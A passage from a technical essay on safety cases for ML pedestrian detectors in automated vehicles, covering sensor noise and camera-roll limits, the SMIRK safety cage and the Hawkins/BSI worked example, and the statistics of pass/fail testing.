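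Within 80 metres, the safety cage reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the road worker, probably because nobody in the training images was dressed like him. A check for unfamiliar images can therefore cause the system to miss road workers.

Noise could set off the same check. A small network compresses the part of the image around each detected person and then reconstructs it, and SMIRK rejects the detection if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. The compressed version has only about 3% as many values as the original, too few to reproduce random noise, so noise of level σ adds roughly σ² to the error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of σ = 0.063, almost exactly the level in the earlier example of a dim street, would reach that threshold by itself. Resizing the image around the person removes some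 noise, which raises the noise level the check can tolerate, but the ordinary reconstruction error lowers it.

SMIRK also never rechecks an object it has rejected, so one noisy image of a pedestrian could stop it from braking for that person at all. A noise requirement for such a system has to cover the detector and the safety cage together, because a detector that tolerates σ = 0.1 does not help if the cage rejects its detections at σ = 0.06.

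The position results are flattering too, because the camera in the simulated images never pitched.

In the final tests of the whole system, SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a cone, cube or other simple shape. By the 3/n rule, 25 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the ODD.

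### What "upright" means when the camera tilts

SMIRK's robustness requirements also cover people's size, appearance and pose. The pose requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians "irrespective of their upright pose with respect to the camera". Borg and colleagues limited it to upright people, and SMIRK is not designed to recognise anyone sitting or lying on the road. The safety case therefore does not cover someone who has fallen in front of the car, even though the car would still need to brake for them.

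The wording leaves it unclear whether "upright" is relative to gravity or to the camera. If the camera rolls by 6°, a person standing straight appears tilted by 6° in the image, and one assessor could count this person as upright while another does not. The requirement would be clearer if it defined "upright" relative to gravity, for example as leaning by no more than 10°, and stated the permitted camera roll separately. The tester would then have to add the two angles, since a person leaning 10° to the left can appear at 16° in the image when the camera rolls by 6°.

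### The BSI example

The worked example in Hawkins concerns a YOLO detector for stop signs, but its structure would suit a pedestrian detector. It derives a detection requirement from the number of missed signs that the car's safety analysis allows per 1,000 miles, the car's braking and the camera's frame rate. The detector must find signs on the car's path in 95% of images within 80 metres. The detected position of a sign must also be within 1.2 metres of its true position.

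The example then replaces these requirements with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which loses part of the original requirement. A detector that finds 92% of signs and never reports a false one can have an average precision of 0.92. It would pass despite missing 8% of signs, more than the 5% originally allowed. Hawkins says developers must justify the threshold against the original requirements. For pedestrians, it would be simpler to keep the miss rate as the requirement.

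The detector must reach 0.90 across six conditions (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage), which do not include sensor noise or camera roll. Most levels of the six conditions are words such as "low" and "high", which a tester cannot measure. The levels make 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. The example has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, an average of 0.7 images per type in each combination, and uses synthetic images to fill some of the gaps.

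Before the detector receives an image, another program may remove sensor noise, and may reject the image if it is too noisy or too dark. A rejection can trigger a safe response from the car. The limit on σ would fit well at this stage, because the detector would then have to work only up to the noise level at which the program starts rejecting images. Hawkins gives no value for that level. The developers would also have to count how often the car rejects images, since a limit that stops the car on every unlit road restricts the ODD.

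The example uses images from a different camera than the one in the car, on the grounds that the two cameras have comparable performance and the images have the same resolution. That is too little evidence for a noise limit, because cameras with the same resolution can differ in read noise. Developers should compare the two cameras' noise at each gain setting.

In tests with artificial haze, the chosen detector kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The requirement includes "high" fog, but the example doesn't establish whether that is above or below 0.5. A requirement that used the term "high noise" would be just as hard to compare with test results.

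### An argument for one noise limit and one roll limit

The invented detector used earlier can serve as a short example of a safety argument. It must miss no more than 3.3% of pedestrians 50 metres away when the car travels at 60 km/h. Restricting the ODD to roads with a sideways slope of at most 2% lowers the largest expected roll to 4.0°. The engineer claims that the detector tolerates noise up to σ = 0.03.

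| | Noise | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses at most 3.3% of pedestrians at every σ up to 0.03, at any permitted roll | The same holds at every angle from −4.0° to +4.0°, at any permitted σ |
| Context | Up to 60 km/h; a minimum light level; σ measured in the detector's input | Up to 60 km/h; sideways slope of at most 2%; people standing upright relative to gravity |
| Evidence | Noise measurements from hot cameras at the minimum light level; tests on 2,000 independent scenes | Measurements of camera tilt in cars on the road; the same scenes rotated through the whole range |
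| Assumption | Added Gaussian noise does as much harm as the camera's real noise | A miss in one image does not persist until it is too late to brake |
| Weakest step | From test noise to real noise | From single images to a whole approach |

The camera's noise determines the minimum light level. With the highest read noise and dark current assumed earlier, the camera reaches σ = 0.03 when a dim pixel collects about 127 electrons, which takes four times as much light as the dim street provided. The claim does not apply on darker roads, so the car needs a lower speed there and a separate claim for that speed.

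By the invented formula, the detector could meet its budget up to σ = 0.055 at a roll of 4°, but the engineer could hardly prove it. A test on 2,000 scenes shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3.3% only if the detector misses at most 52 people. At σ = 0.03, its true miss rate is 2.25%, and it would pass about 87% of the time. At σ = 0.05, its true rate is 3.05%, still within the budget, but it would pass only about 13% of the time. The limit in a safety case therefore has to be lower than the highest noise the detector can tolerate, unless the engineer runs a much larger test.

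The noise argument is weakest where it relies on Gaussian noise. In the earlier calculation, processed camera noise was almost three times as strong as Gaussian noise of the same σ over an area the size of a distant person's torso. If that were true of this camera, passing the test at σ = 0.03 would show tolerance of only about σ = 0.01 in real images. The proposed comparison with mannequins in dim light would show whether Gaussian noise is an adequate substitute for this camera's noise.

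Relying on synthetic images is less of a problem for roll, because rotating a picture reproduces a rolled camera quite accurately. However, a detector with a rolled camera may miss the same person throughout an approach, in which case the earlier calculation permitted only 0.45° of roll. Driving towards mannequins with a deliberately rolled camera would test this directly. The 4.0° figure is a sum of assumed tolerances, and measurements from cars in service could show that it is too low.

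### Changing a limit after the test

If the detector fails at 4.0°, the team can legitimately claim 3.0° instead only if they also change the bracket or the ODD so that the camera stays within 3.0°. Hawkins mentions a similar option for fog, where the developers could renegotiate the requirement so that the system has to operate only up to a certain fog level. If the team changes only the number in the safety case, cameras on the road will still reach 4.0°, which the claim doesn't cover.

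Repeated testing also makes a pass weaker evidence. A detector that is just over its miss budget has about a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the developers test it five times on new scenes, adjusting it slightly between tests without improving it, the chance of at least one pass rises to 23%. Reusing the same scenes is no better, because the developers can gradually fit the detector to them. They should choose the limit on development images, write it down with its reason, and then test the detector against it once on images they have never used. If the detector fails, the safety case should record that failure alongside any later pass.
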